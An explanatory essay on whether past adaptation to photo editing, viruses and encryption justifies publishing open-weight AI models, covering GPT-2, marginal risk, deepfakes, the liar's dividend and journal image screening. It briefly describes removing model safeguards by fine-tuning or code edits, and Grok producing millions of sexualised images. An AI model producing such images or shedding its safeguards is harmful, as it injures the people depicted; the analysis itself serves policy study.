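# How society adapted to photo editing, spam, computer viruses and encryption, and what that implies for open AI models

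## The argument that society will adapt to open AI models

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, stay on their developers' computers. Users reach them through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for abuse and withdraw access. Many people call open-weight models "open source", although most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private.

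Both sorts of model are dual-use, meaning they have beneficial and harmful uses. A model that drafts a persuasive letter for a charity can also draft one for a fraudster. Unlike the publisher of an open model, the developer of a closed one can at least try to tell the two users apart. One common response from people who favour publishing weights is that society has already adapted to other freely available software with harmful uses, including image editors, bulk email, computer viruses, hacking tools and strong encryption. The strength of this argument depends on what happened in those cases and, even more, on why it happened.

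### What release makes irreversible

A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete a file, and this deters casual users. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that determined users can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

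Once the model is released, the developer also can no longer see what people do with it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can't keep the safeguards in place either, because a model learns to refuse dangerous requests through training, and further training on harmful examples (fine-tuning) can undo this. One person who removes the safeguards can pass the modified model to thousands of others. Fewer people could misuse the very largest models, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

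The benefits come from the same properties. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, researchers can inspect the weights directly, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model themselves when no large company would do it for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models, depending on the ability in question. It also links open-weight models to many incidents of misuse.

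### What adaptation means

"Society will adapt" can mean many things. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as adjusting other parts of society to reduce the expected harm from a technology, without changing which abilities exist or how they spread. It contrasts adaptation with "capability-modifying" measures, which change the technology or limit who gets it. Climate policy likewise distinguishes adaptation, such as building sea walls, from cutting emissions.

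Under this definition, a historical case is not evidence that society can adapt to a tool left alone if the harm faded because a government restricted the tool or its maker weakened it.

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of five steps: somebody develops an ability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation works on the last three steps. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular recipient. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if somebody falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The wider damage follows when the criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses,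 and people die as a result.

Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. The company can hide its staff's names and contact details, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter. Defence tries to stop the messages from working once they are sent. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious mail, and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the harm if the theft succeeds. False documents planted among the real ones make the haul less useful, and the government can discourage employees from going to work for the buyer if their know-how would fill the gaps in the documents.

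Adaptation takes deliberate action, not just getting used to a threat. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, and someone had to invent the airbag. Effective measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to adapt "resilience", and describe adaptation as a cycle of spotting a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. They say the cycle can fail if the technology changes faster than institutions can respond, or if the first round of damage is permanent.

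### The dispute over GPT-2

The comparison between AI and earlier software took on its familiar form in 2019. On 14 February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in passable prose. OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company also predicted that the public would have to become more sceptical of text online, as was already happening with images. So both sides of the quarrel that followed expected some adaptation, but they disagreed about whether it would be enough and what burdens it would bring.

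In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang sorted dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons, engineered viruses and the atom bomb, and deceptive ones, such as deepfakes, Photoshop and the printing press. Knowing about photo editing protects a person from a doctored photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects nobody from fallout. Zhang therefore saw no choice but to restrict access to destructive technologies, even though restrictions are heavy-handed and leaky. He thought the better defence against deceptive ones was to tell as many people as possible what the technology can do.

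Zhang cited Photoshop as evidence that society can adapt. He argued that Stalin could deceive people by erasing executed rivals from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be faked. Photoshop, whose release he dated to 1988, gave schoolchildren the same power, and thirty years later society had come through "relatively unscathed" because everyone knew about it. He expected society to adapt to synthetic text in the same way. But he thought a short delay between announcing a method and releasing the code might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and that sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies should never become easy to get. He also doubted that GPT-2 was much of a threat, since the unicorns in a story OpenAI had showcased have one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

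Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He accepted that the public had grown wary of photographs and that awareness helps. But he argued that people have always communicated mainly through language, and that pictures mostly support what the words around them claim. People who distrust pictures can still rely on words, but they have no obvious fallback if they can't trust words either.

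His other point was about cost and scale, and his example was astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Before GPT-2, anyone who wanted a thousand fake comments could pay people to write them, which was slow and expensive, or fill in a template, which was cheap but easy to spot. Somebody had used templates to flood the US Federal Communications Commission with comments against net neutrality, and the near-identical wording gave them away. A language model can produce fake comments that are both cheap and hard to spot. Zelikman's example is a problem for Zhang because awareness does little to help a reader, who may know that half the comments under an article could be fake but still can't tell which ones are.

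Zelikman compared adaptation to learning to live underwater because nobody can stop the flood. Websites could verify every user, but this would end anonymity, and people would sell verified accounts. Users could listen only to those they already trust, but they would then be choosing to live in echo chambers. They could also write at greater length than a machine can manage, but this would work only until the machines improved. He conceded that others would probably reproduce the model within months, and that the governments and companies with most to gain from it could build their own. His disagreement with Zhang was therefore narrower than the titles suggest. He accepted that society would adapt, but thought that what it would lose by adapting should be taken into account.

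OpenAI meanwhile released GPT-2 in steps, to give people time to study each version before a stronger one appeared. Versions with 124 million, 355 million and 774 million parameters came out in February, May and August 2019, and the full model followed in November, nine months after the announcement. In its August update, the company reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The update also described a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuned versions could produce propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company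 thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9 percent accuracy, with very few false alarms.

OpenAI reported in its November 2019 release note that it had seen "no strong evidence" of GPT-2 being misused. People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or cases of anyone doing it. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

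This is thin evidence for adaptation. The full model was not yet public when OpenAI wrote the note, so the finding covers only the smaller versions, over nine months at most. The absence of harm could mean that society had adapted, or that the model was too weak to be worth misusing. The model's weakness is the better explanation, because hardly anyone had adapted. Readers still found the text convincing, and the detectors did not work well enough.

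Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the decision to withhold it five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later, with much better systems and less serious results than he had expected. The mass production of low-grade content for money, which nobody had listed, was the most disruptive use. Misuse grew once the tools became simple to use. Clark suspected that withholding the model had provoked rivals into building copies, and he did not conclude that it had been right. He reckoned that a model which cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 would cost about $250 in 2024, and he thought no policy of restriction could last when the price fell that far.

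A model that can do serious damage is a better test of the argument. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its closed model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work, and this time the company had results to support the decision. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use), including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two for its predecessor.

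Such attacks also do not fit neatly into Zhang's division. Publicity alone can protect people from a fake photograph, but a computer with a flaw is just as open to attack after its owner has read about the danger. Yet the owner is better placed than the victim of a bomb, because installing a patch, a software change that removes the flaw, gives complete protection against that particular attack. Society adapts to these attacks by repairing software, which takes labour and time that scepticism does not.

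### The argument in its current form

The most developed recent version of the argument therefore relies on repair. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) contrast two policies, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation tries to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. It was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because they require enriched uranium, a chokepoint that most harmful uses must pass through and that a few parties control. They argue that AI has no such physical chokepoint, and that since open models trail closed ones by only a few months, enforcing nonproliferation would require licensing, bans on publishing weights and steadily growing state control over research. Resilience spreads defences across society so that no single failure is fatal.

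The historical support for this argument comes largely from computer security. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine across a network, did billions of dollars of damage. The response was to pay people who report flaws, build safer browsers and operating systems, automate testing and patch more promptly, without restricting access to computers or the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar example in fuzzers, free programs that search for software flaws and that became core tools of defence. The US government did try to restrict encryption. It imposed export controls, sought guaranteed access to private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

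These precedents do not all support the same claim. Worms did real harm, and people repaired the systems that had let them in. With encryption, the state feared harm but stopped trying to prevent it through restrictions, and the benefits proved very large. How much harm followed is a separate question. The comparison with worms is also imperfect, because computers stayed freely available, not the worms themselves. A model that can draft a contract or write a working attack on request is partly like a computer and partly like a worm.

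Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the upper hand for a time, when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies remain poorly defended and will be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Above all, they acknowledge that resilience takes money and coordination that governments have so far failed to supply. One of their historical examples also weakens their case, since widespread terrorism followed the invention of dynamite and brought an expansion of FBI surveillance.

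These concessions weaken the claim from "society will adapt to open models" to "society can adapt if it invests in doing so." Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI, so much of the support for the claim has to come from the history of earlier software.

### Marginal risk

Both sides can overstate their case by counting the wrong harm. A language model that repeats what an encyclopaedia already explains about a pathogen adds little danger, however alarming the text looks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk, the extra risk that open models add beyond closed models or existing tools such as web search. Their procedure has six steps:

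1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. The marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people seemed considerable to them. Abusers had long made such images with Photoshop, but once someone has fine-tuned an open image model on a particular victim, people with no skill can produce them on an ordinary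 laptop or phone.

That finding also weakens the Photoshop precedent. Public awareness of fakes cannot prevent this harm, because the victim of such an image suffers even if every viewer knows it is fake.

Kapoor and colleagues gave software flaws a low rating in February 2024 on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence. The results from Claude Mythos Preview put the last assumption in doubt, so the rating needs to be redone for any open model that reaches a similar level.

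Marginal risk also has a weakness when it is used to judge each release in turn. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases compound. If each new open model raises the expected harm by 5 percent over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but ten releases raise it by about 63 percent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Assessors would miss this total if they compared each model only with the previous one instead of with a fixed baseline.

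### What an analogy has to show

The argument from history compares society's responses to the old and new harms, whereas marginal risk analysis compares the harms themselves. The historical argument needs more premises than people usually give it. Its premises are that an earlier technology was freely available and its harm stayed tolerable, that a particular cause kept the harm tolerable, and that the same cause is at work for open AI models. The conclusion is that the harm from open models will stay tolerable too.

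Much of the dispute concerns the middle two steps. Photoshop and language models are both software, both dual-use and both the subject of early alarm, but none of these similarities limited the harm from Photoshop, so they don't support the conclusion. Zhang did better than most who use the comparison because he named a specific cause, public awareness, which Zelikman could then dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan also name a cause, which is that defenders could use the same flaw-finding tools as attackers and knew their own systems better. That is plausible for a large software company but much less so for a rural hospital with no security staff.

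The first step can also fail. The harm may have been less tolerable than people remember, particularly for those who suffered it. The conclusion may also result from the choice of cases, because a list of only the technologies that societies left unrestricted omits uranium. And adaptation through trial and error, such as patching software after each worm, gives little reassurance about a biological weapon, because the first error could leave no chance to learn from it.

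Five questions bring out whether a historical case can bear the weight that the argument puts on it:

1. What did people fear? If the harm they predicted never came, the case may show only that they forecast badly.
2. What happened? The record may include harms that nobody predicted, as it did with GPT-2.
3. Who adapted, and by what means? A fix that a few companies can apply for everyone is a different precedent from one that requires millions of people to change their habits.
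4. How long did it take? The answer matters because open models follow closed ones so quickly. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, calls the interval before a new ability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer.
5. What harm remained, and who bore it? This includes the price of adapting, such as the anonymity that Zelikman expected people to lose.

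## Photo manipulation in news and public life

Hugh Zhang relied on Photoshop as a precedent, but alarm over digital photo editing began several years before Photoshop went on sale. In February 1982 National Geographic ran a cover photograph of a camel train passing the pyramids of Giza. The staff had electronically moved the pyramids closer together to fit the horizontal original onto the vertical cover. Susan Goldberg, a later editor of the magazine, conceded in *How We Spot Altered Pictures* (2016) that it had deserved the outcry that followed.

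By the end of the decade many large newspapers and magazines owned computer systems, costing $300,000 to $2 million each, that could do the same. Publishers bought them mainly to save money on production. J. D. Lasica's *Photographs that lie* (Washington Journalism Review, 1989) describes what else editors did with them. At the Asbury Park Press, an editor removed a man from the middle of a news photo and filled the gap with a copy of the wall. The Orange County Register turned the sky a smog-free blue in all its outdoor pictures of the 1984 Olympics. Rolling Stone erased a pistol and holster from a cover shot of the actor Don Johnson because its editor opposed handguns.

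George Wedding, director of photography at the Sacramento Bee, thought that photographs might stop being a record of fact within three or four years. Lasica wrote that the 1980s were becoming the last decade in which photos could count as evidence of anything. He asked whether courts could keep admitting them, and what a supermarket tabloid would do once it could afford the equipment.

Photo editing soon became more affordable. Thomas Knoll, a doctoral student, wrote a program for displaying and modifying images in 1987 and developed it with his brother John. They named it Photoshop in the summer of 1988, which probably explains the date in Zhang's essay. Adobe did not ship version 1.0 until early 1990, according to Shustek's *Adobe Photoshop Source Code* (2013). It cost $895, according to Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history*, and buyers also needed a Macintosh. Adobe sold more than 3 million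 copies over the next ten years.

People feared that easy editing would destroy the value of photographs as evidence. But in all of these early scandals, the publication itself had altered the picture, and a publication can discipline its own staff.

### How newsrooms responded

News organisations also had an old rule against doctoring photographs. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), by the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, traces the rule's origin, drawing on the historian Andie Tucher. Until the 1880s most photographs in illustrated newspapers were handmade copies, many embellished. Printers kept retouching photographs after they learned to reproduce them directly, and in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine remarked that everybody faked. Reporters in the 1880s also added invented details to their stories, but by the late 1890s they were presenting themselves as a profession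 committed to facts, and they turned "fake" from a neutral trade term into an insult. News photographers then used the insult against colleagues who doctored pictures. The change took decades and was never complete. In the 1920s and 1930s the New York Evening Graphic still printed staged and composite pictures, often sexualised images of women.

This history also weakens Zhang's claim that few people in Stalin's day knew about faked photographs. Soviet readers may well have known less about them than Americans did, but the knowledge was decades old. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, the New York World asked who could still trust a photograph.

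When the Associated Press moved to digital processing in 1990, the year Photoshop went on sale, it needed few new rules. Its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, sent the staff a policy that banned any change to the content of a photograph, and Nieman Reports later reprinted it. Staff could still crop a picture, adjust its tones and lighten or darken parts of it, as they had in the darkroom, but they could retouch only scratches and dust. The code of the National Press Photographers Association, the profession's main body in the United States, similarly forbids manipulation that misleads viewers or misrepresents the people shown.

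Employers enforced these rules. On 31 March 2003 the Los Angeles Times printed a front-page picture of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians to take cover near Basra. The photographer, Brian Walski, had merged two photographs taken moments apart to improve the composition. An employee of the Hartford Courant, which also ran the picture, noticed that several civilians in the background appeared twice, according to the American Journalism Review (AJR). The Times reached Walski by satellite phone and fired him when he admitted it. The paper explained the breach to readers in an *Editor's Note* and printed the two originals beside the composite. Its director of photography, Colin Crawford, told Poynter (2003), a journalism institute, that he didn't know what the paper had left if readers couldn't count on its honesty.

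Reuters went further in August 2006, after bloggers spotted repeated patterns in the smoke over Beirut in a picture by Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer covering the war in Lebanon. Reuters withdrew the picture, found a second altered one, stopped working with Hajj and removed all 920 of his photographs from its archive.

Readers came to rely on the publisher accountable for a photograph, because the photograph still could not be trusted on its own. Most readers of the Los Angeles Times could not have spotted the composite, but they did not need to, because the paper employed a known photographer, had editors who could demand the originals, and stood to lose its reputation. National Geographic now asks photographers on assignment for their raw files, the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor, just as it asks writers for their notes.

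Even professionals sometimes break the rules. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017) reports that World Press Photo, a leading photojournalism contest, disqualified 22 entrants in 2015 for manipulating their pictures. The contest also brought in computer checks for tampering, which some scientific publishers use on research images. In a survey published the same year, also reported in the paper, a quarter of photojournalists admitted that they at least sometimes altered the content of photos. The rules don't constrain people who have no job, contract or prize to lose.

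### Whether public scepticism did the work

Zhang gave the credit to the public, who learned that pictures can be fake. If that is right, people who know about photo editing should be able to use that knowledge, for example to tell a doctored picture from a real one.

Nightingale and colleagues ran two experiments on this. In the first, 707 people each looked at ten photographs online, five of them altered. The researchers had airbrushed a face, added or removed an object, distorted a building or a tree, made a shadow fall the wrong way, or done all four at once. Participants had no time limit and spent an average of 44 seconds on each picture. They judged 66 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They caught 60 percent of the altered pictures and wrongly suspected 28 percent of the originals. They located the altered area in 45 percent of cases,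 compared with 24 percent expected by chance.

For the second experiment, with 659 people, Nightingale took the photographs herself so that nobody could have edited the originals. Accuracy fell to 62 percent. Participants caught 65 percent of the altered pictures, slightly more than in the first experiment, but they also rejected 42 percent of the genuine ones.

Participants in these experiments were asked to look for editing. A newspaper reader gets no such prompt and spends far less than 44 seconds on a picture, so everyday performance is probably worse. In the first experiment, people who thought that more than 70 percent of the photos around them were manipulated caught more of the fakes, without rejecting more of the originals. The effect was small, and Nightingale and colleagues wanted it replicated before drawing strong conclusions.

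People can be fooled by a fake photograph even when they suspect it and check it. The philosopher Regina Rini gives an example in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2019). In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, vouched for photographs of fairies that two girls had taken in Yorkshire. He knew that photographs could be faked, and he had sent the negatives to technicians at Kodak. He had also considered whether the girls had posed cardboard drawings, but decided that they could not draw well enough. Sixty years later the women admitted that the fairies were cardboard drawings.

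AI-generated pictures are even harder to spot by eye. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) summarizes recent experiments as showing that people do only slightly better than random guessing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries in which people often performed at or below chance when judging images, audio and text.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) warns that teaching people to spot deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, can make them doubt authentic pictures. John Ternovski and P. M. Aronow told people that deepfakes exist and then showed them a political video. According to Last Word on Nothing's *Waiting for deepfakes*, the viewers gave up and decided that whatever they were watching was fake, rather than looking harder for signs of fakery.

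Awareness alone therefore seems to lower belief in both true and false pictures. It would have been a poor defence in 1990 if newspapers had not also been checking pictures.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Widespread doubt helps anyone with something to hide, a benefit that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". A politician caught by a genuine report or recording can plausibly claim it is fake because everyone knows that fakes exist.

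In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested for the effect in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians who had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story false. The politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true in one version, and accused political opponents of a smear in another. A comparison group read no reply.

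The lie worked against written stories, raising support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. Even supporters of the other party viewed the politician more favorably. The lie mostly failed against video, raising support in only one of four tests, the November 2022 test of the accusation against opponents. *Cry fake news and gain support*, a summary of the research, adds that a fact-check could erase the politician's gain.

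The lies did not reduce trust in the media, but trust was low even in the comparison groups, where only 23 to 33 percent of people said they trusted the media. This is a problem for a defence that depends on people trusting publishers, although someone who distrusts "the media" may still believe a particular newspaper.

Genuine video may be easier to discredit than these results suggest. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 with a German sample of 182 people. They watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, along with an allegation of drunkenness. Some then read an apology from the politician, and others read a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7,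 while those who read the apology rated both at 3.0. The false claim also made people more inclined to think that the video was manipulated.

The comparison favours the liar, though, because an apology admits the offence. No group read the story without a reply, so the study can't show how much of the gap arose because the lie helped and how much because the apology hurt. Belief that the video was fake explained only about a sixth of the gap. The participants were also mostly students, judging foreign politicians they had probably never heard of.

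The tactic has worked in Sudan, even though the public knew its target, Hmedti, very well. He leads the Rapid Support Forces, the army's rival in the civil war. Early in the war, army supporters spread the story that he was dead and that all footage of him alive was AI-generated. Results from deepfake detectors contradicted the story. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a Beam Reports survey in which 378 people had seen a video of Hmedti after his supposed death. About 47 percent of them distrusted it or were unsure.

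### Social norms against an independent check

Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree about how much a society loses when people can dismiss recordings like this. Rini starts from the premise that most of what anyone knows comes from other people's testimony. Recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. They can expose a lie, as the White House tape did when it caught Richard Nixon ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's Watergate inquiry. More often they deter lies, because people who know that someone may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it accurately. Rini therefore calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony. They can serve as one because viewers don't have to trust the person holding the camera the way they have to trust a painter. Once convincing fakes are easy to make, viewers do have to trust someone, and the recording becomes one more piece of testimony.

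She considers the objection that society got used to Photoshop and will get used to this. One of her answers is that film grips people more than still pictures do, so losing faith in it will be more disturbing. Another is that AI can flood the public with conflicting fakes until people stop trying to judge them and believe whatever suits them.

She also points out that AI could quickly produce a fake made to order. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter and said no camera had caught the alleged incident. Reporters soon found two videos from different angles, which settled the matter because nobody believed a newsroom could fake such footage overnight.

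Rini's last answer, which she thinks may be the most important, is that people could tolerate losing some trust in photographs because they still had video to check them against. If she is right, AI now takes away one of the things that made Photoshop tolerable.

Habgood-Coote argues that recordings have always depended on trust. He compares a camera to a thermometer, whose reading is worth believing only if people have designed, used and maintained it properly. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who argued in 2016 that photography remains credible because the people who use it as evidence treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. Video depends on similar norms, which people were breaking before deepfakes with misleading cuts, false captions and altered playback speeds. In his view, deepfakes add to these violations and make video less reliable, but do not make it a different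 kind of evidence. Since press photography recovered from an age of routine faking, he sees no reason to expect a collapse now.

The history of press photographs supports Habgood-Coote, because norms and sackings, rather than sharper-eyed readers, kept them credible. His case is weaker for a video from an anonymous account, since nobody can be sacked for it. He was also reassured by how hard it was to make a good deepfake, which in 2023 still required skill, many pictures of the target and considerable computing power. AI tools have since removed most of that difficulty. The American experiments fit Rini's account rather well, since in 2021 and 2022 people who dismissed a written report generally believed a video. The German experiment and the Sudanese survey suggest that this trust in video may not last.

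Habgood-Coote's remedies go beyond norms. He suggests making "deepfake" a term of abuse, as journalists once did with "fake", but also banning forums, removing the profit from deepfake pornography and taking down open-source deepfake tools. Taking down the tools restricts the technology, so it is not adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues use the term.

### The banknote detector in Photoshop

Adobe also put a limit on Photoshop itself. In 2003 it added a component, supplied by a group of central banks, that recognises banknotes. Someone who tries to open a detailed scan of a modern note gets a warning instead of the picture. Users soon found ways round it, and GIMP, a free image editor whose code anyone can change, has no such check. But the detector still hinders a casual counterfeiter who owns only Photoshop.

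A restriction like this is practical because Adobe sells a finished program that few customers can alter. It also helps that central banks can design their notes so that software recognises them.

The developer of an open-weight image generator has no comparable way to enforce a restriction. Users can delete a check that runs as a separate program alongside the model. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, came with a filter for sexual images that users could switch off with a small change to the code. Fine-tuning can remove trained refusals, as it does in language models. Keeping sexual pictures out of the training data makes the ability harder to recover, but users can still fine-tune the model on such pictures. They can also ignore a licence that forbids the practice, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers have trouble enforcing such terms. An ordinary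 photograph of a schoolgirl also contains nothing to show whether she agreed to its use, whereas a banknote carries features designed for machines to recognise.

### Sexual images made without consent

A fake sexual image, unlike a doctored news photo, does harm even when nobody believes it. Rini cites a Reddit user who in 2018 asked a deepfakes forum for a fake gay sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. The user expected everyone to know it was fake but thought it would still finish Kadyrov's reputation. Habgood-Coote similarly argues that viewers of deepfake pornography can work out that the actress never made the film, but that it still treats women as interchangeable bodies and spreads that attitude. The newsroom remedy doesn't help here, because a boy who passes such a picture around his class doesn't need to keep readers' trust.

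Open models for making such pictures are easy to find. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt, found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image generators on two popular model-sharing sites, each fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 percent depicted women, and many were advertised for making sexual images. Fine-tuning a model took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

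In February 2026, UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated from surveys in 11 countries that at least 1.2 million children had been the subject of sexual deepfakes within a year. That figure includes deepfakes made with both open and closed tools, and closed tools can do a great deal of damage. Around New Year 2026, people on X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. X then restricted the feature, which the developer of an open model could not have done.

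Governments have mostly targeted the people who make or share intimate images without consent, and the sites that carry them. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In Britain, since February 2026, it has been an offence to create such an image of an adult, even if the creator never shares it. These measures are adaptation because they don't change the image generators. But the 48 hours begin only after the victim has found the image and asked for its removal, and by then other people may have saved it.

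## Altered images in scientific papers

A scientific journal doesn't employ its authors, so it can't sack them for doctoring an image as a newspaper can sack a photographer. It relies on peer reviewers, researchers in the same field who assess a paper before the journal accepts it. They are about as expert an audience as an image can have, and they have long known about image editing, so if awareness were enough to defeat fakes, it should have worked in journals. As early as 1992, the board behind Molecular and Cellular Biology told authors to name the software used on computer-generated images, because such images could be manipulated.

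### How researchers alter images

Much of the evidence concerns western blots, a common laboratory test for a particular protein. A researcher separates the proteins in each sample by size along a lane of gel, then applies an antibody that attaches to the protein of interest. If the protein is present, a dark band appears at the expected position. The finished picture shows rows of dark smudges on a grey background.

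A cheat can copy a band into an empty lane on a blot, erase an inconvenient band, or darken one band but not its neighbours. Some researchers reuse a whole blot, flipped or shifted sideways, and label it as a different experiment. With micrographs (photographs taken through a microscope), they paste cells from several views into one picture, or present overlapping pictures of one specimen as different specimens. Many people alter images only to tidy them, but erasing a smudge can also remove a real but faint band.

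These changes can leave a straight edge beside a pasted band, or the same specks of background in two places. A reviewer checking whether the bands support the argument has little reason to compare specks, and colleagues may not look either. *Journals Find Fakery in Many Images Submitted to Support Research* (Young, 2008) describes a University of Pennsylvania researcher who had repeatedly pasted the same bands into a figure. An editor noticed during a spot check in 2005. The laboratory's director had never thought to look for tampering, partly because he had trained when images were still on film.

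### Screening at the Journal of Cell Biology

The Journal of Cell Biology was the first journal to check systematically for altered images, and it began after its staff found one by chance in 2002. They were formatting the figures for an accepted paper when they noticed that someone had changed the intensity of a single band. According to the journal's *History*, the original data showed that the change affected the interpretation, and the editors revoked their acceptance.

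Mike Rossner, the journal's managing editor, announced that specialists would now examine the image files of every accepted paper. The journal had recently moved to electronic submission, and Rossner (2002) explained in *Figure manipulation* that most reviewers printed the files, which hid many manipulations visible on a screen. He worried that reviewers would catch less cheating, not that it had become more common.

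The journal published rules in 2003. The central rule, reproduced in the Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct*, is that "no specific feature within an image may be enhanced, obscured, moved, removed, or introduced." Authors may adjust brightness or contrast across a whole image if this hides nothing. They must show where they have joined pieces of different gels and disclose any adjustment that affects some shades more than others. If a figure looks suspicious, the editors ask for the original data.

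Rossner estimated in Pearson's *CSI: cell biology* (Nature, 2005) that about 20 percent of accepted manuscripts had at least one figure that the authors had to remake. In January 2006 he said that 25 percent of papers accepted since 2002 had a manipulated figure, according to UPI's *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006). Most of these authors had broken the rules innocently and could supply a proper image. The journal revoked its acceptance of about 1 percent of papers because the manipulation affected a conclusion or the authors could not produce the originals. Reviewers had already approved all of these papers.

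The check added about 30 minutes per paper, yet few journals adopted it. Many put the rules in their instructions to authors but did not enforce them. In *Hwang case review committee misses the mark*, Rossner (2007) called this a fraud on the scientific community. Authors could also submit a rejected paper to another journal. Rossner told Young that one paper his journal had rejected was published elsewhere with the same problems still in it.

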